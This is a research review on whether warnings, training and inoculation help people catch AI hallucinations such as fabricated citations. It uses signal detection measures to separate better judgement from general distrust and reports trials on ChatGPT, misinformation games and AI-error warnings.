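Even so, a quick lookup can give false reassurance. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 hallucinated references in 14 computing education papers, including one with a real title, the correct venue and a correct DOI, but the wrong authors. A search for the title would succeed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) argues that checking web addresses catches every type of fabricated citation in an earlier classification, because each type produces an invalid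 address. That check would not catch every hallucinated reference, since the one with the wrong authors had a correct DOI.

Learners should therefore compare all the details with the record. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential details. Titles deserve the least weight, since earlier studies summarised in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that when models cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often. A complete match proves only that the source exists, so learners still have to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

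### Training people to check

The lookup suggests a reply to the objection that hallucinations have no visible signs. Training can teach people common types of error and the habit of checking for them, so they don't need to notice anything suspicious in the text. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes several such types, including author lists that recombine real-sounding surnames but match no paper, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. Each part looks correct by itself, so readers can find the error only by comparing the whole citation with the record.

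Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, similarly recommends that people trying to detect lies ignore how a speaker comes across and check the verifiable details of what he says, because confident and friendly people who give detailed accounts are not always honest. The same advice applies to fluent answers from a language model.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism prompted by features of an answer from skepticism prompted by its category, such as numbers, policy provisions or citations. The second kind can get around the truth default, because a reader can recognize a citation even when she can't tell that it is false. If she follows a rule to look up every citation before using it, she will check even the ones she doesn't suspect. The rule also need not make her reject true answers, because a real citation will normally pass the check.

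There is some evidence for this approach. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch errors and rely on it more appropriately in three domains. The study did not test the full inoculation method, because participants received only descriptions of failures. None of the studies in the review compared categories of content, so it is unclear whether people check the riskier ones more. The approach also suits citations better than a long biography, where almost every sentence contains a detail that could be wrong.

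If most of the benefit comes from the checking habit, a plain checklist might work as well as inoculation. The theory's distinctive prediction is that threat motivates people to use what they have learned. Komissarov proposes a randomised trial that would compare inoculation-based teaching with factual teaching and no teaching, and measure people's actual decisions after a delay. A fourth group given only the checklist would show whether the weakened examples add anything.

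## How can better detection be told apart from general distrust?

A trial that compares inoculation with a plain checklist needs a score that rises when people get better at judging AI answers, but not when they merely reject more of them. Signal detection theory provides such a score, called d-prime. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip on the screen was a plane or static. An operator who reported every blip as a plane would miss none, but his reports would be useless for telling planes from static.

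### Hits, false alarms and two formulas

For hallucinations, the signal is a wrong AI answer and the response is to reject it. Each decision then has one of four outcomes.

| | Person rejects the answer | Person accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | Hit | Miss (over-reliance) |
| Answer is right | False alarm (under-reliance) | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers a person rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right answers they reject. Over-reliance is therefore 1 − H, and under-reliance is F.

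The theory assumes that every answer raises some doubt in the reader. Wrong answers raise more doubt on average, but some right answers seem more doubtful than some wrong ones. On a graph, doubt forms two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The reader rejects an answer when her doubt exceeds a threshold. Training that improves her judgement moves the curves apart. If training only makes her more suspicious, it lowers her threshold, so she rejects more answers of both kinds while the curves overlap as much as before.

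Two formulas separate these effects:

d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. D-prime measures discrimination as the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is zero for anyone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often. The criterion, c, measures response bias as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. People with a positive c lean towards accepting answers, and those with a negative c lean towards rejecting them.

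Suppose a reader rejects 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Her d-prime is about 1.05 and her c is 0. A lecture on AI errors then lowers her threshold for rejecting an answer by half a standard deviation without improving her judgement. She now rejects 85% of wrong answers and 49% of right ones. Her d-prime is still about 1.05, but her c has fallen to −0.5. Researchers who counted only the wrong answers would report a gain of 15 percentage points. Subtracting the share of right answers she rejects from the share of wrong ones is safer but still misleading, because the difference falls from 40 points to 36 although she is as good a judge as before.

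### A trial with Estonian students

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured both how often students accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected correct ones. The evidence is fairly direct because the students judged real ChatGPT output, although the errors were in reasoning rather than in citations or facts.

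Puppart and Aru invited 72 schools, and ten took part. In October 2024, 42 final-year students completed the online questionnaire. The researchers excluded five who had spent less than 30 seconds on the training text and one who had rushed through the whole task. Of the remaining 36 students, 19 had received the training and 17 were in the control group.

Both groups read a short introduction that described ChatGPT's strengths. The training text also explained how the model predicts the next word, how to write good instructions for it and where it fails. It included screenshots of real errors, some with corrections. One correction explained that Jaan Tõnisson was an Estonian statesman, not a wrestler, and named the actual winner of the country's first Olympic silver medal. The text also warned that ChatGPT's errors are unpredictable and that it sounds confident when wrong. Students spent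 an average of 4.3 minutes on this text, compared with 0.9 minutes on the control text. The labelled errors make the training similar to passive inoculation, but much of the text covered other topics.

The students then worked on eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for 7th and 8th graders. Each came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. The researchers chose wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a careful reader could find. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and if they declined, they chose from four other options.

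The first two rows of this table give Puppart and Aru's results, and the others follow from them.

| | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Under-reliance | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Hit rate, H | 0.441 | 0.513 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.191 | 0.368 |
| d-prime | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Criterion, c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

For the control group, z(H) is −0.148 and z(F) is −0.874. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives a d-prime of 0.73. Halving their sum and reversing the sign gives a c of 0.51. The same steps give the figures for the trained group.

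The trained students rejected somewhat more of the wrong answers than the control group did, but this difference in over-reliance was not significant. They also rejected many more of the right answers, and this difference in under-reliance was significant (p = .025). Both groups leaned towards accepting what ChatGPT told them, but the trained group leaned less. A weaker lean (a lower c) isn't bad in itself, because the best threshold is near the midpoint when half of all answers are wrong. However, the trained students were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They made the right decision about ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% in the control group.

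Puppart and Aru considered whether the training had caused a general aversion to ChatGPT. They thought this explanation fitted poorly, because aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. If the trained students had kept the control group's d-prime and only become suspicious enough to reject 36.8% of right answers, they would have rejected about 65% of wrong ones, but they rejected 51%. Aversion could therefore explain only part of the result, and the rest is either a real loss of discrimination or chance.

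Chance is a serious possibility. Each student saw only four right answers, so the significant difference in under-reliance amounts to less than one puzzle per student. The difference in d-prime is 0.36, and its standard error would be about 0.3 even if every decision were independent, an assumption that makes the estimate look more precise than it is. A d-prime calculated from group averages is also not the same as the average of the students' individual d-primes. To calculate those, researchers would need to adjust the scores of the quarter of students who rejected no right answers, because their F is zero and z(F) is infinite. These figures illustrate the method well but are weak evidence that such a text does harm. Puppart and Aru also cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

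Similarly, longer thought was associated with rejecting ChatGPT's answer, whether or not the answer was wrong. Students who thought longer about the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru link to slower, more analytical thinking. But students who thought longer about the right answers also rejected more of those.

### The dispute over inoculation games

Researchers have argued much more about the same problem in games that teach players to recognise misinformation. That debate is about false news written by people, so it applies only indirectly to hallucinations.

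*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five earlier papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19. Most of the original analyses compared average ratings of false posts before and after play. In two of the papers, the researchers had collected ratings of true posts but left them out of the main analysis or did not report them.

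Participants had rated each post on a seven-point scale, which allows a more detailed analysis than a choice between true and false. Researchers can treat each point on the scale as a threshold and calculate its hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting these pairs of rates gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike d-prime, this measure does not require the two bell curves to be equally wide. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured bias on a scale from −1 to 1, on which higher numbers mean a stronger tendency to call everything false. They treated true news as the signal, so a "conservative" participant in their paper is a distrustful one.

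The table shows some of their results. An asterisk marks a significant change.

| Group | Discrimination, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 2019 (13,564 people) | .88, .91* | −.09, .04* |
| *Bad News*, 2020 (96 people) | .73, .75 | .07, .24* |
| Control group, 2020 (102 people) | .70, .71 | .03, .07 |
| *Bad News*, second 2021 experiment (54 people) | .74, .77 | .05, .20* |
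| *Go Viral!*, second 2021 study (151 people) | .86, .89* | .05, .21* |
| Control group, same study (235 people) | .84, .86* | .08, .11 |

In most experiments, players became more distrustful but no better at telling true posts from false ones. The main exceptions are weaker evidence than they seem. In the 2021 study, the control group improved almost as much as the people who played *Go Viral!*. In the 2019 study, the researchers invented the false items but took the true ones from major news events that many players would have known about. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* adds that players rated the true items close to the top of the scale from the start, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

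A test using AI answers could easily repeat this flaw. If a researcher mixed fabricated court rulings with famous real ones, participants could pass by recognising the famous names. The real rulings should be as unfamiliar to participants as the fabricated ones.

Seabrooke and her colleagues also tested the game. An earlier study with 1,002 people in India had found a clear gain in discrimination, but everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after it. The second set may have been easier. Seabrooke's team gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination was .73 before the game and .72 after it, and bias did not change significantly either. Each set had only two true headlines, a weakness this experiment shares with many others on the game.

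*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) also reported on four teams that repeated the 2020 experiment with more true posts. In all four replications, the game reduced belief in false posts and reduced belief in true posts by as much or nearly as much. The paper points out that the change in bias is ambiguous, because players may have seen all posts as less credible or may only have started using the rating scale more strictly. This difference matters for training people to spot AI hallucinations, because stricter ratings on a questionnaire may not affect what people do with an AI's answer.

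Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why the game might fail to improve discrimination. It gives players little practice in recognising true news, and some of the features it teaches also occur in good journalism (reputable newspapers can be highly polarised). A lesson on hallucinations could fail in the same way. Students taught that oddly precise page numbers are a warning sign would start rejecting real citations, which have precise page numbers too.

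Researchers who support inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They estimated discrimination and bias together in a statistical model that allowed for differences between experiments. Both games and videos consistently improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, and neither increased response bias. According to Stafford, inoculated people caught more of the unreliable items than the control groups did at any given rate of false alarms.

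Stafford found this result fairly convincing but was concerned that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, because a flaw they shared would affect the combined result however many participants there were. He suggested that the false items might have had unrealistically clear signs of being false. People could then learn to spot those signs without becoming much better at judging ordinary news.

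Another large analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion. It combined individual data from 30,530 participants in 30 experiments. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve people's ability to tell true information from false, and made them more likely to judge information as false. Paying people improved this ability without changing how likely they were to judge information as false. This suggests that some participants already knew how to tell the difference but had not been trying very hard.

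An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found a small improvement in telling credible from misleading content (d = 0.20), but it did not use signal detection. Seabrooke and colleagues note that in the experiments included in both it and the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly made real news seem less credible as well. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) published a critique, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

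Both large analyses have tens of thousands of participants, so sample size cannot settle this dispute. Both sides also have a problem with independence. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used data from the research group they were criticising, and both of them also worked on the Indian experiment. The four-team replication is therefore especially valuable, and its results favour the critics. However, it tested only *Bad News*, whereas Simchon and colleagues also included videos. *Bad News* alone probably does little to improve discrimination, but it is still unclear whether inoculation in general does.

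### Spotting manipulation and spotting falsehood

The disagreement may come partly from what participants have to tell apart. In the video experiments described earlier, they had to recognise a manipulation technique, often in posts the researchers had made up, with no checkable claim. A person might become very good at this and still believe false statements written in neutral language.

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments that tested this possibility with 7,286 people. The headlines were based on real examples of true and false news, and the researchers varied whether each one was emotionally manipulative, so some true headlines were manipulative and some false ones were not. An inoculation video about emotional manipulation helped the participants who watched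 it identify manipulative headlines, as in earlier research, but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

The researchers then combined the video with an accuracy prompt, which draws people's attention to whether content is accurate. Neither part worked alone, but the combination improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones by increasing belief in the true ones. In signal detection terms, this lowered F and raised d-prime. Researchers who recorded only how many false headlines people rejected would have missed this benefit, just as they would have missed the harm in the Estonian trial.

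Stephan Lewandowsky worked on both this paper and Simchon's, so these results do not fit neatly into a conflict between supporters and critics of inoculation. They also suggest a limit on how far the favourable meta-analysis applies to hallucinations. Hallucinated answers usually have no manipulative wording, so the skill the video taught would be of little use. The accuracy prompt may be more relevant, because users busy with a task often do not think about whether an answer is true, but that is a guess from research on news headlines. A direct test would give participants real AI answers, with the true and false ones matched for topic and style, and ask which are correct.

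### Doubting, checking and relying

D-prime and c describe people's decisions but do not show how they reached them. In the Estonian trial, students rejected wrong answers 69 times. According to Puppart and Aru's counts for each puzzle, the students then chose the correct solution only 22 times. Picking at random from the four options would have produced about 17 correct solutions. On two of the four puzzles, 35 rejections led to just three correct solutions. All 69 rejections count as hits, but many of these students had probably not found ChatGPT's error. Some may have made a different error, and others may have just distrusted the answer.

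Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between skepticism, verification and reliance, which helps tell better detection apart from general distrust. They also separate verification attempts from successes, because a person can check an answer without finding its error. For example, a title search may not reveal that a citation has the wrong authors.

Few researchers measure all of this. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people use AI answers. All 18 examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism, and none covers all three. They note that researchers often infer a change in skepticism from a change in reliance. One study on the list, by Pak and colleagues, calculated discrimination and bias for a quiz in which a chatbot mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones. The study varied how polite the chatbot was and did not train anyone.

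Self-reported learning and confidence are poor substitutes for measuring people's decisions. The trained Estonian students reported learning more about using ChatGPT wisely than the control group did, but their decisions were no better. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people received advice from a language model on logic and estimation problems. Three interventions, including a disclaimer, reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions but generally did not help people use good advice and reject bad advice. In some conditions, participants became more confident after making poor decisions about whether to rely on the model.

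Counting only attempts to verify would give people credit for ineffective checks. A student might open a search page for every answer and still accept the wrong ones because she does not know what to compare. Researchers therefore need to record what she looked up and whether she found the error.

Reliance is the most important outcome, but by itself it gives trainers little idea of what to improve. If trained users still accept many false citations, they may not have thought of checking and need a reminder, or they may have checked badly and need better instruction. Reliance also depends on the test. Participants' d-prime reflects their knowledge and their ability to spot internal errors, and if they can use a search engine, it also reflects whether they use it and how well.

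Training that builds a good checking habit might look like a failure in a study of attitudes. A lawyer who now looks up every citation might report as much trust in AI on a questionnaire as she did before the training, even though she catches the invented rulings and keeps the real ones.

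## Does telling people that AI makes mistakes protect them?

The simplest way to encourage people to check an AI's answers is to tell them that it makes mistakes. According to Blanchard and colleagues, organisations that try to influence how users respond to AI errors mostly rely on such notices. These notices contain a forewarning but no refutation. Researchers have also tested longer messages that explain why AI makes mistakes, and one study added an activity.

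These experiments provide only indirect evidence about hallucinations because they tested deliberate errors, not spontaneous ones. In several, the researchers had a language model write misleading text. In others, they made up the advice themselves and attributed it to an AI. This let them decide in advance which answers were false, but a deliberate error may be easier or harder to notice than one a model makes while trying to answer correctly.

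### A one-line warning

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) reported an early, encouraging result in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answer each of 54 general questions in three ways: truthfully, with subtle fabrications (a "minor hallucination"), and with obvious fabrications (a "major" one). They presented the request as a game to get round the model's training against making things up. In one example, the true answer was white, the minor hallucination was "pale violet hue", and the major one was a brilliant neon green, along with a claim that space agencies were keeping this secret.

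Each of the 419 participants, all in the United States, saw six answers of each kind in random order. For about half of them, every answer came with a line warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The researchers based the wording on ChatGPT's notice at the time.

Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning unsure. The researchers counted a hallucination as detected if the rating was 1 or 2, and a true answer as recognised if it was 4 or 5. Because two of the five ratings were correct for each answer, someone rating at random would be correct 40% of the time, rather than the usual 50%.

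| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor hallucinations detected | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major hallucinations detected | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Average rating of true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating of major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 |

Participants detected minor hallucinations less often than chance, with or without the warning. They tended to believe what they read, so they did badly on false answers that seemed plausible but well on true ones, recognising 72% across both groups. Random ratings would therefore not necessarily have been better overall.

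The warning significantly lowered ratings of both kinds of hallucination and left ratings of true answers unchanged. The gap between true answers and minor hallucinations grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points. Warned participants therefore seem to have become better at telling true answers from false ones, not just more suspicious, although the researchers compared average ratings rather than d-prime. But the effects were small, and warned participants still failed to reject about two thirds of the minor hallucinations. They clicked "dislike" on false answers more often than unwarned participants did, but were about as likely to "like" or share them.

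The experiment probably shows a warning at its best. Two thirds of the answers were false, so the warning was usually relevant, whereas a user in 2026 may see the same notice beneath dozens of correct answers in a row. Participants also had nothing to do but judge the answers, and many may have known enough to catch the errors once they tried. Nahar and colleagues note that more motivation cannot improve detection in people who lack the ability or knowledge.

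They also expected newer models to be only slightly more convincing than GPT-3.5, because earlier research had found diminishing gains from larger versions of GPT-2. That research is a weak basis for predictions about the models of late 2026, which can fabricate realistic version numbers and quotations from manuals.

### The same idea with medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, found no benefit from ChatGPT's standard notice. In their randomised trial, 186 fourth-year medical students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, with reasons for choosing the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. One group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

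Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly reduce their trust further. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it fully, the students gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking.

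The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the warning multiplied the odds of detecting a hallucination by about 1.4. An equally strong effect on the medical students would have multiplied their odds of accepting ChatGPT's diagnosis by about 0.7. The students' trial estimated 1.09, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.46 to 2.59, includes 0.7. So the trial found no sign of a benefit, but it was too imprecise to rule out one that large.

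The tasks also differed, which could matter more than the wording of the warning. Nahar's participants judged answers that were either true or false. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately wrote cases with signs of both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice contained no clear error for a warned student to catch, even by rereading the case.

The medical students had also committed to a diagnosis before ChatGPT disagreed with them, so they had a reason to question its advice even without a warning. Chatbot users often haven't formed their own answer first, so they may need a reminder more. This trial is therefore weak evidence about users who start out trusting the AI.

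A warning could also encourage people to check an answer even if it doesn't change their decision. Among the students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .059). *But it sounded confident*, a study of AI medical advice, found that disclaimers modestly affected people's willingness to seek a second opinion, but the effect depended heavily on the medical scenario. Neither result shows that people would have found an error.

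Warnings may become even less effective as people get used to them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people who see the same disclaimer repeatedly may stop noticing it. Others may take it as a sign of openness and trust the system more. A study that tests a new warning in a single session cannot show how people will respond after seeing it every day for a year.

### Stressing the risk of error

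A more specific warning could tell people how often the AI is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this warning and a general one in three experiments. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative, depending on whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended a classification for each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on 10, all with the same mix of dark and light cells. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its error.

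In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing about accuracy. In the second, some of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The third, with 243 participants, repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI throughout.

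The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment and message | With AI advice | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: No information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
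| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute's first experiment is better evidence for giving people an error rate than for a particular way of phrasing it. They conclude that it is better to stress the AI's risk of error than its accuracy. The "20% wrong" group did do better on average than the "80% correct" group, but the difference was not significant. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better only than the group with no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

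The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while people had the AI's advice. Once the AI was off, the warned group made fewer errors than the unwarned group, but this difference was not significant either. The researchers still infer some protection because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had AI, while the warned group did not. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups would have been.

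The messages did not seem to make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, all three groups performed about equally well on samples where the AI was right. But participants could see the correct answer in the picture, and those who worked without AI rarely got these samples wrong. When a chatbot gives a false date, nothing in its answer shows that the date is wrong, so a warned user would have to check it elsewhere.

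In the third experiment, more than 80% of the AI-assisted participants said they had noticed errors in the recommendations, whether or not they had read the warning. Yet both the warned and unwarned groups misclassified about a third of the samples the AI got wrong. Evidently, people can know that an AI makes mistakes and still accept a particular mistake, even one they can see.

A stronger instruction did not work better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told some participants to remain skeptical and review each piece of AI advice, and gave others neutral instructions. In four experiments with 131 people in total, participants either sorted geometric shapes or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The researchers made up the advice and made it less accurate partway through. A signal detection analysis indicated that the skeptical instruction did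 not improve performance and may have made it worse. Participants also reported more trust and less distrust after the advice deteriorated, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Unlike a chatbot, the supposed AI gave no explanations, so participants had only a label to review.

### Explaining why AI can be wrong

Longer messages can explain the reason for a warning. In an Australian randomised trial, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, 592 adults without a university education saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, a set of images on the same subject, or neither. Both the animation and the images lowered trust in ChatGPT and made people less inclined to ask it questions that would normally need a clinician's judgement. On a five-point scale, the average intention to ask such questions was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69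 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Intentions to ask lower-risk questions did not change.

This kind of message may protect people by discouraging them from asking the chatbot some questions. That is useful, especially as people became less willing to use ChatGPT only for some purposes. But the trial did not measure whether they could spot a wrong answer.

Spearing and colleagues tested more directly whether such an explanation makes people less likely to be misled. They used source-focused inoculation, which explains in advance why a source, here AI, can be wrong. Their two experiments had 1,223 participants in total, all from the United States.

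In the first experiment, 603 people read an article. Most read a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The researchers prompted ChatGPT to write this article and then edited it. They chose the topic because a pilot test indicated that people had usually heard of the idea but lacked detailed knowledge or a firm opinion. A control group read a harmless article about a retiring radio host.

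One group saw the misleading article under a human author's name, and four saw it under ChatGPT's. Of those four, one first read a 174-word inoculation explaining that AI can repeat biases in its training data and cannot tell accurate from inaccurate information when it writes. Another first read a similar passage praising AI, a third saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article, and the fourth saw no extra message.

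After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and their general trust in AI-generated information. The inoculation significantly reduced trust, while the disclaimer and the praise did not significantly change it. None of the three messages significantly affected agreement with the article's claims. The article was about equally persuasive whether its stated author was a human or ChatGPT.

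The researchers suspected that inoculated participants distrusted the article but did not know enough to find its flaws, so they compared inoculation with debunking in a second experiment with 620 people. The new misleading article contained seven arguments supported by made-up experts, statistics and quotations. One argument cited a fictional Professor Michael Roberts, who had supposedly shown at a fictional conference that tax incentives raised innovation by 30%. The new article was much closer to a typical hallucination than the first, although the researchers had again asked for falsehoods.

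The new inoculation was 301 words long and matched the article well. It warned that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and studies and attach them to real or fake experts. The 77-word debunking came after the article. It told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. One group received both messages.

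Because the groups were about equal in size, the square root of each published F statistic is roughly proportional to the difference between two group averages. Comparing these differences gives a rough estimate of how much of the article's influence remained after each treatment, as a percentage of its influence with no extra message.

| Treatment | Influence remaining, experiment 1 | Influence remaining, experiment 2 |
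|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 90% | Not tested |
| Inoculation | 89% | 70% |
| Debunking | Not tested | 57% |
| Inoculation and debunking | Not tested | 24% |

In the first experiment, the inoculation had no larger effect than a one-line disclaimer, and neither effect was significant. In the second, the inoculation's effect was larger but still not significant (d = 0.25, p = .071). An experiment with about 100 people in each group would detect a true effect of this size less than half the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.5, so the true benefit could be anywhere from nothing to as large as the average for classic inoculation (0.43).

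Debunking significantly reduced the article's influence. But its advantage over inoculation was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that correcting people afterwards is better than preparing them. Only the combination lowered agreement to a level statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The researchers describe this as eliminating the influence, which may be a little strong, because about a quarter of the estimated influence remained.

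The combination is harder to use against hallucinations, because somebody must know that an answer is false before they can debunk it. A newspaper can debunk an article that thousands of people have read, but a chatbot user is often the only person who sees a given hallucination.

### Why lower trust may not be enough

Spearing and colleagues offer several explanations for why participants who distrusted the source were still influenced by it. Participants may have thought that they would notice any misinformation and that the warning was meant for other people. They may have found the arguments plausible or in line with their existing views. Another explanation, that participants lacked knowledge, led to the second experiment. It fits the results fairly well, because the inoculation seemed to help more when the debunking supplied some of the missing facts.

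They also suggest that discrediting a source may work best for people with moderate knowledge. Experts can reject a false argument without a warning, and novices may be unable to find the flaw even with one. People in between might be able to find it but not bother to look unless warned. This is untested, but there is evidence that paying people improves their judgement of news, which also suggests that some people don't use all the knowledge they have.

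The warning about the source may also have had so little effect because Spearing and her colleagues chose a topic on which most people had no firm stance. In the earlier studies of ordinary persuasion, forewarning helped people resist messages that opposed their existing views, but Spearing's participants had little to defend.

The experiments measured how far a misleading text changed people's views, which is only part of what matters for hallucinations. Participants rated their agreement with claims such as that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society, but they were not asked to pick out the fabricated evidence. A reader could realise that Professor Roberts was probably invented and still agree with the claim, or could find the whole article unconvincing without identifying anything false in it.

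The participants also read a finished article rather than using a chatbot themselves. None of them read an accurate AI-written argument about the topic, so the experiments cannot show whether the inoculation would also have made people reject true information. Spearing and her colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The method also used only part of McGuire's inoculation design. The passages explained that AI can fabricate evidence, but participants did not work through a weakened example and learn how to refute it, so they got no practice in checking whether this professor existed.

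### Adding an activity

*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* compares passive and active versions of a source-focused message. Some of its 400 participants read a misleading AI-written article that presented the nanoparticles in sunscreen as dangerous, and the others read a neutral one. Before the misleading article, one group read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, a second also did an educational activity, and a third received no preparation.

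Both kinds of inoculation reduced trust in AI-generated information and weakened the article's influence on beliefs about sunscreen. The active version had larger effects, but neither removed the influence completely.

The benefit of the passive version seems to contradict Spearing and colleagues' results, but the two are compatible if such messages have a small effect, because experiments with around 100 people per group would detect a significant benefit only some of the time. The topic may also have helped, since people's views on sunscreen ingredients are probably less tied to their politics than their views on taxing the rich. They may therefore have been more willing to discount an article from a source they distrusted.

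The active version's advantage fits the idea that people need to do something with a warning before it changes their judgement, but it differs from McGuire's early experiments, in which reading worked better than writing. However, the active group got the activity on top of the explanation, so its larger benefit could come from extra time and attention as well as from taking part. A fair test would give the passive group an equally long text.

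As in Spearing's experiments, the inoculated participants read only misleading text, so the study cannot separate better judgement from general distrust.

### When a warning adds only suspicion

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) included true items and measured discrimination and response bias separately. The experiment, run in November 2023 with 897 Canadian adults, was about deliberately fake news, so it is less directly relevant to hallucinations than a test of chatbot answers would be.

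One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. Its example was a fake article about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes, illustrated with a realistic picture. A second group watched a video about making art with the same tools, including a poem about a car made of potatoes. A control group saw no video. Neither video gave tips for recognising AI-generated content, and Tulin and colleagues call the treatment a forewarning, not an inoculation.

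Participants then saw eight news items, each with a headline and a picture, and judged whether the event had happened. Four items were genuine and four were false and AI-generated. D-prime, a measure of how well people tell true items from false ones, was 0.12 in the control group and 0.14 after the disinformation video, so the video's viewers did no better than the control group. The paper gives 0.52 for the art group, but this must be a misprint, because the confidence interval beside it runs from 0.03 to 0.38. The differences between the three groups were not significant.

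The disinformation video seemed to make people more suspicious. Viewers had 16% higher odds than the control group of calling an item fake, which corresponds to about four percentage points. The effect was similar for genuine and false news. Most viewers wrote afterward that they felt scared and no longer knew what to believe.

This increase is uncertain. When the researchers calculated one bias score for each person, the three groups did not differ significantly (p = .117). The significant result came from an analysis that treated each person's eight ratings as independent, which can make a chance difference appear significant. The video clearly failed to improve discrimination by any useful amount, but the evidence that it harmed trust in genuine news is modest.

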